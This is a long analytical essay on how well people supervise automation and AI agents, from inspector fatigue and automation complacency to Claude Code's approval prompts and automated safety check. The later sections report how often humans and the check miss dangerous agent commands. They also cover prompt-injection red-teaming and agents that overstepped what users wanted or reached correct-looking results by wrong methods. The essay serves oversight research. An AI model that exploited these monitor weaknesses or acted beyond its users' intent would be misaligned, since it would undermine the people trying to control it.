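People who check work can also save effort by finding fewer problems. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) asked whether the result of a food-safety inspection depends on its place in the inspector's daily schedule. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection of the day, which would add up to about 9% fewer on the fourth visit than on the first. They cited 5.1% fewer when a visit was likely to run past the end of the shift, though this may have more to do with wanting to go home than with fatigue.

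*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, used thousands of inspections and also found that inspectors cited more violations at a restaurant when the one they had visited just before had a worse compliance record. Tiredness does not explain this. In signal detection terms, an inspector's criterion seems to shift with what she has just seen. If the clerk's criterion does too, a long run of correct invoices will make her more lenient towards the next one.

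Hospital staff show a larger decline in a simpler duty, cleaning their hands. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai, Milkman, Hofmann and Staats, 2015) used electronic records of 13.7 million occasions on which 4,157 caregivers in 35 American hospitals should have cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell more when the work was intense, and recovered more after a longer time off between shifts. Caregivers still know how to clean their hands late in a shift, so this looks like a loss of willingness rather than ability.

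Baseball umpires have less chance to skip work, because they must call every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, and cameras record whether they were right. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Archsmith, Heyes, Neidell and Sampat, 2021) found that umpires were more accurate on calls that mattered more, but that concentrating on earlier calls made them less accurate later. This loss of accuracy disappeared after the short break between innings, much as breaks helped Mackworth's observers. Umpires also seemed to save attention when they expected important calls ahead.

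### Mammograms, telephone nurses and parole judges

The largest experiment on the subject, the CO-OPS trial reported by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2016, found no harm from fatigue. In England, two readers examine each woman's screening mammograms, usually in batches and often in the same order. If readers miss more cancers near the end of a batch, reading in the same order makes both likely to miss cancers in the same women. In the trial, which covered almost 1.2 million women, the second reader went through a randomly chosen half of the batches in the opposite order. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were reversed and 0.87% when they were the same, a difference well within chance.

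This could mean that readers did not decline, or that they did but the second reader made up for it in either order. In 2024 the researchers reanalysed the trial's data for 360 individual readers. As a batch went on, readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. Their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer, measured by d′, improved. Cancer is about as rare in these mammograms as errors are in the clerk's invoices, so rarity alone does not make detection decline.

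Decision fatigue is the claim that making one decision after another lowers the quality of the later ones. Its most famous evidence is a study of 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight judges in Israel (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*). Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After the judges stopped to eat, the rate returned to about 65%.

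The enormous size of this effect is one reason to doubt it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. The original team replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for this. Glöckner showed in 2016 that much of the pattern could arise without tiredness. Favourable rulings take longer to hear and write, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end each session with short refusals. The study is now weak evidence for decision fatigue, though the objections do not prove that judges never tire.

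In *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses in Sweden who assess patients by telephone. The system assigns calls almost at random, so late callers resemble early ones. The study found no sign that nurses decided differently as a shift wore on. In each main test, the data fitted no effect more than 20 times better than they fitted the decision-fatigue hypothesis.

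### What could reconcile the results

Some of the conflict comes from comparing different lengths of time. A batch in the CO-OPS trial typically held mammograms from a few dozen women, so the trial is little evidence of how well a reader performs in the ninth hour of work. Pencavel's curve bends only after 49 hours of work in a week. Someone could read every batch well and still do poor work at the end of a very long week.

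Control over pace and breaks also matters. Mammogram readers can slow down over a difficult image or stop for coffee, whereas a caregiver on a busy ward cannot choose when the next patient needs her. Expertise probably helps too. English readers see thousands of mammograms a year, and in the Dutch call centre the fatigue effect was much larger for agents in their first year than for longer-serving ones. But people who tire easily may also be the first to leave. If so, the experienced staff in such studies look resilient partly because those who tired easily have gone, and a clerk told to supervise might do worse than they do.

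The most persuasive difference between these jobs is how much a worker gains by doing less, although none of the studies tested it directly. An inspector who overlooks a violation has less to write up and gets home sooner, and a caregiver who skips handwashing saves time on every bedside visit. In both jobs the omission usually goes unnoticed. A mammogram reader or a telephone nurse has to give an answer in every case, and a careless answer saves her much less time. The clerk who approves an agent's steps is more like the inspector late in the day than the mammogram reader. She can agree with one click, but to object she has to look up the purchase order, write a note and wait for the agent to try again.

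## Why people miss the errors of a machine that is usually right

When the clerk agrees with the agent in one click, she is right 99 times out of 100. Unlike Mackworth's observers, she sees a proposed answer at every step, from a machine that has earned some trust, and she no longer does the work that used to keep her aware of what was going on. This can lead her to miss errors even when she is rested and has just started working.

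### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than the task warrants because it has usually been right. At first, a clerk supervising an AI agent that processes invoices compares every supplier name. After ten invoices she has found no errors and her inbox is filling up, so she starts to check every third step, then every tenth. If the agent picks the wrong supplier in a step she skips, nothing alerts her, and she goes on believing that it needs little watching.

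In the classic demonstration, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered with a joystick and managed fuel while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to notice any that the computer failed to correct. For half of the participants, the computer corrected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between the two.

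In one experiment, people whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the averages as 82% and 33%. Whether the constant computer was good or poor made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on unless something disturbs it. But even the better computer missed one fault in eight, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong.

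The effect also depended on having other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) included a version in which watching the gauges was the only task. People then caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. An earlier study for the US aviation regulator, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found no reliable sign of complacency, possibly because its participants also had nothing else to do.

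A reliable machine does not fail several times in ten minutes, so in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who also had other tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who only had to watch the same complex display did equally well in both periods. But detection also declined when people's only task was a simpler kind of monitoring, so giving a supervisor a single job would not be a complete remedy.

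Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her attention between them, and she should rarely look at a gauge that hardly ever fails. Even the best schedule of checks will therefore miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than that schedule required, and most of the early experiments counted only misses. If the clerk's manager also expects her to clear her inbox, she may be dividing her time sensibly and still miss half of the errors.

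Professionals miss things too. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each acted as the monitoring pilot, who keeps watch while a colleague flies, and had to call out when the aircraft approached an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, and only one made all nine of their callouts. They did not get worse during a flight, but the flights averaged only 16.5 minutes.

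Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were free, but only 42% when they were talking or operating a system as the callout came due. Because they were free most of the time, 20 of the 35 misses still happened when they had nothing else to do. When the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the time. They often saved their daydreaming for gaps between callouts. During arrivals, which have no such gaps, they daydreamed anyway and missed callouts.

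In its account of the study, UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, claims that even careful selection or training is unlikely to make people better at watching computers. The experiment did not compare methods of selection or training, so it cannot support that claim.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong output in place of one's own judgement. While a complacent clerk does not open the purchase order, a clerk with automation bias may open it, see a different supplier name and decide that the AI agent probably knows something she doesn't. Because she sees the agent's answer before forming her own, she tends to look for reasons it might be right and gives less weight to anything that contradicts it.

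In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in another simulated flight. All the students had gauges they knew were fully reliable, and some also had a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two thirds of the students who had it took that action, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

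The 59% could reflect complacency as much as bias, because students who relied on the aid may not have looked at the gauges. The wrong actions are harder to explain by inattention alone, though some of those students may not have looked either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and it is similarly hard to know whether they saw the water and trusted the machine or were looking at the screen.

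### Losing track of the work

A clerk who posts invoices by hand learns details along the way, such as that one supplier has just changed its name and another tends to bill twice. When she delegates the posting to an AI agent, she stops doing the work that taught her this. She may still see every entry on the screen, but she understands less of what it means. If the agent stops halfway through invoice 170, she has to work out what it has already done before she can decide what to do next. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

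People who rely on a machine can lose situation awareness, which Endsley divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris had people choose driving routes with an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. The study compared five levels of automation, from no help to a system that made the choice by itself. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide on their own. They had noticed the facts on the screen about as well as the others but understood them less well, most likely because they had been receiving answers instead of working them out. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

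Endsley and Kaber then studied which part of a task is safest to hand over to a computer. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a fast-moving control task in which the computer could suggest options, choose between them or carry out the choice. While the system worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the choice. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worst. This is a problem for the clerk, because typing the entries is the part she most wants to hand over.

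### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is involved, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up each search sooner when tools were rare, and later experiments showed that people also needed stronger evidence before reporting a target.

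Haste may partly explain why people so often miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the problem largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Wolfe's group responded by testing harder images, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

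The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same set on its own. This is compatible with the CO-OPS trial, because rarity can raise the miss rate from the first image without making it rise further as a batch goes on.

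Errors are even rarer with a more reliable agent. Suppose the clerk's next agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong and she checks 400 steps a day. In a five-day week she checks 2,000 steps, two of which contain an error. With a hit rate of 50%, she catches one. If the errors fall at random, she catches none in more than a third of weeks. As far as she can tell, the agent is wrong once in 2,000 steps, which is half its actual error rate. That gives her a reason to object less, and if she does, the agent will seem even more reliable.

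### Better AI, less careful recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better machine produces worse results overall. He had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 applications for a software engineering job, and told them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

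Recruiters given a better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those given a worse one. Those with the worse AI spent longer on each application, followed its recommendations less automatically, and improved with practice. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Their willingness to overrule the AI helped them when it was poor but hurt them when it was perfect.

Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why this might happen. An applicant is either suitable or not, and p is the share who are suitable. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, and a is its precision, which starts at 1 for a useless AI and has no upper limit. After seeing the score, the recruiter's probability that the applicant is suitable is

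P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

She can then accept what the score suggests or spend effort C to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so she makes the effort only when this probability lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so she checks fewer applicants.

Suppose half of the applicants are suitable and C is 0.25. With a useless AI, she checks everyone and makes no mistakes. With an AI that would be right 75% of the time on its own, she checks half of the applicants, and about 6% of her decisions are wrong. With one that would be right 97% of the time, she checks about 4% of them, and 1.5% of her decisions are wrong. In this model, she makes the most mistakes with a middling AI, and further improvement in the AI eventually reduces them.

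The useless AI does so well only because, in the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and argues that AI quality and effort would still be in tension without this assumption. That seems correct, but the balance changes a great deal if careful people also make mistakes, as the clerk does.

More errors get through with a better machine only if the supervisor was catching most of them before. The clerk whose agent makes two errors a week catches half of them and lets one through. If the agent's errors halve, only one is left to miss, so no more get through than before even if she stops looking. A supervisor who catches 90% of the same two errors lets through only 0.2 a week. If the errors halve and she then catches only 50% of them, she lets through 0.5.

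*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick, who writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled". The recruiters did put in less effort, but a session of 44 applications cannot show that anyone lost a skill. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua is a fellow, now presents the experiment as relevant to AI agents. But a recruiter judges one recommendation at a time, which is more like reviewing finished invoices than watching an agent work.

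### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be the hardest ones. The operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

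People are badly suited to both monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited the research that began with Mackworth's clock as evidence that nobody can watch a display for long when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over requires recent knowledge of the plant and skills that fade without practice. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is also unclear on what grounds she should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people.

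Later experiments gave her argument some numerical support. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

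Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of this evidence came from simple laboratory tasks. They studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator with different degrees of automation and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, since the problems they predict arise mainly when the automation fails. A null result from a few expert crews is weak evidence that no effect exists, but it is a good reason not to apply figures from students at a desktop simulator directly to a power station.

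Nuclear operators also have advantages that most office workers lack. They work in crews, follow written procedures, train regularly for failures and have alarms designed to signal them. A clerk asked to monitor an AI agent while she answers emails has none of these, so the laboratory results probably apply to her better than the control-room results do.

### Supervised driving

Google tested this kind of supervision around 2012, when it let employees commute in cars that could steer and brake themselves on motorways. They promised to watch the road throughout, but cameras in the cars recorded them using their phones and putting on make-up, and one fell asleep at motorway speed. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google dropped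 the feature and decided to build cars that would not need a human to step in.

Other research suggests that these employees were not unusually careless. The review *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) links driving automation to more distraction, drowsiness and activity unrelated to driving. Chong and Baldwin call fatigue from having too little to do "passive fatigue". In one simulator experiment they describe, people who monitored an automated car reported more mind wandering by the end, and their pupils shrank steadily, a sign of falling alertness.

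On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and glanced up about a second before the impact.

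The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two to one some months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its drivers. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and had programmed its system to delay hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms. With so little else to stop the car, Uber depended on one person staying attentive on a route she had driven many times.

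Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act when an automated car makes a mistake. In a test by Volvo and its research partners, 76 people drove a highly reliable semi-autonomous car on a track for about half an hour. They were told about its limits and reminded to supervise it. An obstacle then appeared that the car would not avoid. Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, report that 21 drivers crashed even though they had their eyes on the obstacle. Some had apparently expected the car to deal with it, which looks more like automation bias than a lapse of attention.

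Millions of people now face the same problem with driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. In 211 of them, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The regulator lacked good figures for comparable trips without Autopilot, so these crashes do not show that it makes driving more dangerous overall.

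In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation reported that they had found no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. The institute also judged that 11 of 14 such systems had poor safeguards for keeping drivers attentive. In a study of Tesla drivers, attention reminders became more frequent over time but fewer escalated, probably because drivers had learned to do just enough to silence them.

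Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, with about half as many rear-end crashes in the insurers' data. The human drives and the machine monitors for the rare mistake. The clerk could use her agent the same way, posting the invoices herself while it checks her entries, but she would be back to 21 hours of work.

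## How well people check AI agents in practice

Software engineering dominates the use of AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, so most of the evidence on supervising them comes from programmers. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default showed the user an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file, much as the clerk's manager might want the invoice agent to do. Anthropic then made an automated check, instead of the user, the default reviewer of the agent's actions on its individual and team plans. Before the change, the company tested whether people who answer these prompts stop dangerous commands.

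### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each tester worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through the session one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The dangerous command was a seeded error, a known error placed in the work to see whether the supervisor notices it.

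The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%, including 800 in which a tester had approved it. Testers refused the command in only six cases where the check allowed it.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

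A firm that used both and let a command run only if neither objected would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%).

The testers added little, partly because they missed most of the dangerous commands and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the check. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, not six. Whatever got a command past the check seems to have made it look harmless to people too. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to get past both, but 10.4% did.

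The total of 943 also holds only if people would behave the same way with a check in place. They might read even less if they knew about the check, or more if it left them only a few prompts to answer.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. An agent that asked for approval every 18 seconds would reach 50 prompts in 15 minutes.

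This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the late group may have included more careless testers from the start. People who click quickly see more prompts in the same time, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. The late group was also fairly small. The average of 13.6% implies that it included no more than about 28% of the testers, unless testers between the two groups did better than the early group.

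### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code grant 97% of approval prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, the approval fatigue Mitchell and colleagues warned about. But the approval rate alone cannot show this, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If 1% of the invoice agent's steps are wrong, a perfect clerk approves the other 99%. The alert clerk described earlier, who catches eight errors and raises 50 false alarms, approves 94.2% of all steps. A clerk who reads nothing and refuses 3% of the steps at random approves 97%.

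The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This shows that they don't approve everything, but it does not prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. A user may reject a plan that contains no mistake, for example because she prefers another approach or only realises what she wanted when she sees the plan written out. Plans also come up only once or twice in a task, while prompts to approve commands can come up hundreds of times a day.

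Users refuse 3% of all prompts, and testers in the experiment refused 5% of the dangerous ones late in a session. If the testers treated ordinary prompts as other users do, they were by then barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one, as one would expect if they had mostly stopped reading. Early in the session they refused 17% of the dangerous prompts, so many of them must have been reading at least some of the prompts.

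Users' settings also suggest approval fatigue. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Some of these users may have chosen sensibly, for instance because they work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm. But many users would realistically have no check on the agent without an automated one.

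### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run longer. It says that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how the company designed and reported the experiment, but not to dismiss it, since it had a large sample and a simple outcome.

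The testers were working on someone else's project. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, and would know better which commands are unusual for that project. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The true rate for people working on their own projects is probably higher than 13.6%, but the experiment cannot show how much higher.

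It also doesn't report how often the check raised false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) helps fill this gap. In a sample of 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using, the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about four of the 990 correct steps in the clerk's backlog.

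The check has a low false alarm rate, but it misses more dangerous actions as a result. It first runs a quick filter, with instructions to block when in doubt. On its own, this filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage then uses longer reasoning to review whatever the filter flagged. This stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but it cleared some actions that the filter had correctly flagged, so the share of dangerous actions that got through rose to 17%.

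This 17% comes from 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, so the figure does not conflict with the 11% in the later experiment. The cases are also not a fair sample of dangerous actions. Anthropic knew about them because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

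In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change without meaning it to overwrite the code's shared history. The user might catch such a mistake because she knows what she meant, whereas a hired tester in a test environment has few intentions of her own to compare with the agent's actions. The August experiment may therefore underestimate how much a project's owner would add to the check.

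Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had an AI model grade how much harm each one contained. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, both arrangements could have led to the same amount of harm if the safety systems flagged more automated sessions without such harm. Users also chose which arrangement to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

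Outside companies also tested the check against attacks, but they didn't compare it with people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. Only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without the check, so this test is a poor measure of how much the check added.

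Anthropic advised people in March to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves, and repeated the advice in August despite having reported a human hit rate of 13.6%. The advice is consistent with the March document, which distinguishes people who approve every action carefully from those who would otherwise skip the prompts, and says the check may be a step backwards for careful reviewers. The August experiment did not measure the two groups separately.

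The check also addresses a different problem from the clerk's. It is given the user's request and the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of any files or web pages the agent has read, to protect the check from manipulation. A check like this would not have the purchase order, so it could not detect that a supplier's name was one letter out, and posting the entry would look like ordinary work.

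### From approving steps to interrupting

People tend to stop approving an agent's steps one by one as they gain experience with it. In data from early 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that experienced users let Claude Code run and intervene when they think it necessary. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, reports that users' interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

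Digital Watch suggests that these users develop a better sense of when to step in. That may be true, but part of the increase probably comes from no longer approving each step. Someone who approves every step can refuse the next prompt, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her only way to object. The figures also don't show how many interruptions caught a real mistake, or how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

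Automatic approval does not necessarily mean that trust has grown. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

A supervisor has to watch an agent to interrupt it at the right moment, and few developers do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most said they didn't try to follow the agent's reasoning while it worked. They became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation dragged on. Even when they noticed a problem, correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

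These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents now take on much longer tasks. Developers may watch those more closely, or they may be even more likely to do something else while they wait.

### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

The developers rarely watched their agents, so they relied on reviewing the result. Some were thorough, and one said he read and approved every line. But Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts. Developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked odd. When the agent used a tool or programming language they didn't know, they often trusted it because they had no way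 to judge its work.

All four shortcuts save time, and each works in many cases. Checking the plan is reasonable, since a bad plan rarely leads to good work, but an agent can still carry out a good plan badly. Tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. Trusting an agent on unfamiliar work is the riskiest shortcut, because the developer stops checking where she is least likely to notice a mistake by chance. One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

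*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an agent's work is wrong but looks finished. In this laboratory study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in another two. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests despite containing an error, which the researchers call a silent defect. Participants could read, run or change the code, or question the agent, and they moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

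Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants missed the defect despite doing more than running the required tests. But in 23 of those cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in five of these they failed to see what it meant.

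For example, in one task the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would have seen a balance above zero, but to think of that test, she would have had to ask herself what could go wrong with refunds.

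Programming skill helped people find the defects, but familiarity with AI agents didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the manager should probably choose a supervisor who knows the accounts well over one who has used a lot of AI.

The 39% is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap by any one difference. Participants in the laboratory reviewed finished work at their own pace, while the testers answered one prompt after another. Errors were also far more common in the laboratory, where four of the six tasks contained one, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants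 fixed 75% of the silent defects in the task with charges and refunds, but only 8% in another task.

An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the difference could easily be exaggerated. If it is real, it is a serious problem for the clerk, because many correct invoices will usually come between one wrong invoice and the next.

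Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who used AI regularly. Some had deliberately lowered their standards for unimportant work or when they were short of time. One had checked the AI closely at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. One participant knew he ought to check more and blamed a lack of discipline. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, including one who noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

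### Right answers from wrong methods

Checking the result can also fail when the result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final numbers were close enough to the correct ones to pass.

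The researchers looked at how the agent had reached its results and found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With a different fly or a different experiment, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. Similarly, an invoice agent that matched suppliers by the first few letters of their names might get all 250 invoices right this month, then pay the wrong firm when a new supplier with a similar name appeared.

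Another of the laboratory's examples is an error that does affect the result but is hard to see. To label whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air, an agent has to line up two sets of data frame by frame. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label is off by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

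A reviewer could look for such problems in the agent's record of its work, but that can take far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name two cities, the birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the full record ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

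Passi and Singh conclude that placing a person beside an agent is not enough to make it safe, because she also needs usable records, time and the authority to act on what she finds. Their examples support this, but the examples come from a laboratory that was looking for the agents' failures and can't show how often such failures occur. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the two works are not fully independent evidence. In many jobs, a correct answer is enough. If the agent posts an invoice to the right supplier for a bad reason, the supplier still gets paid, and the method matters only because the agent will use it again.

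### When there is more code than people can review

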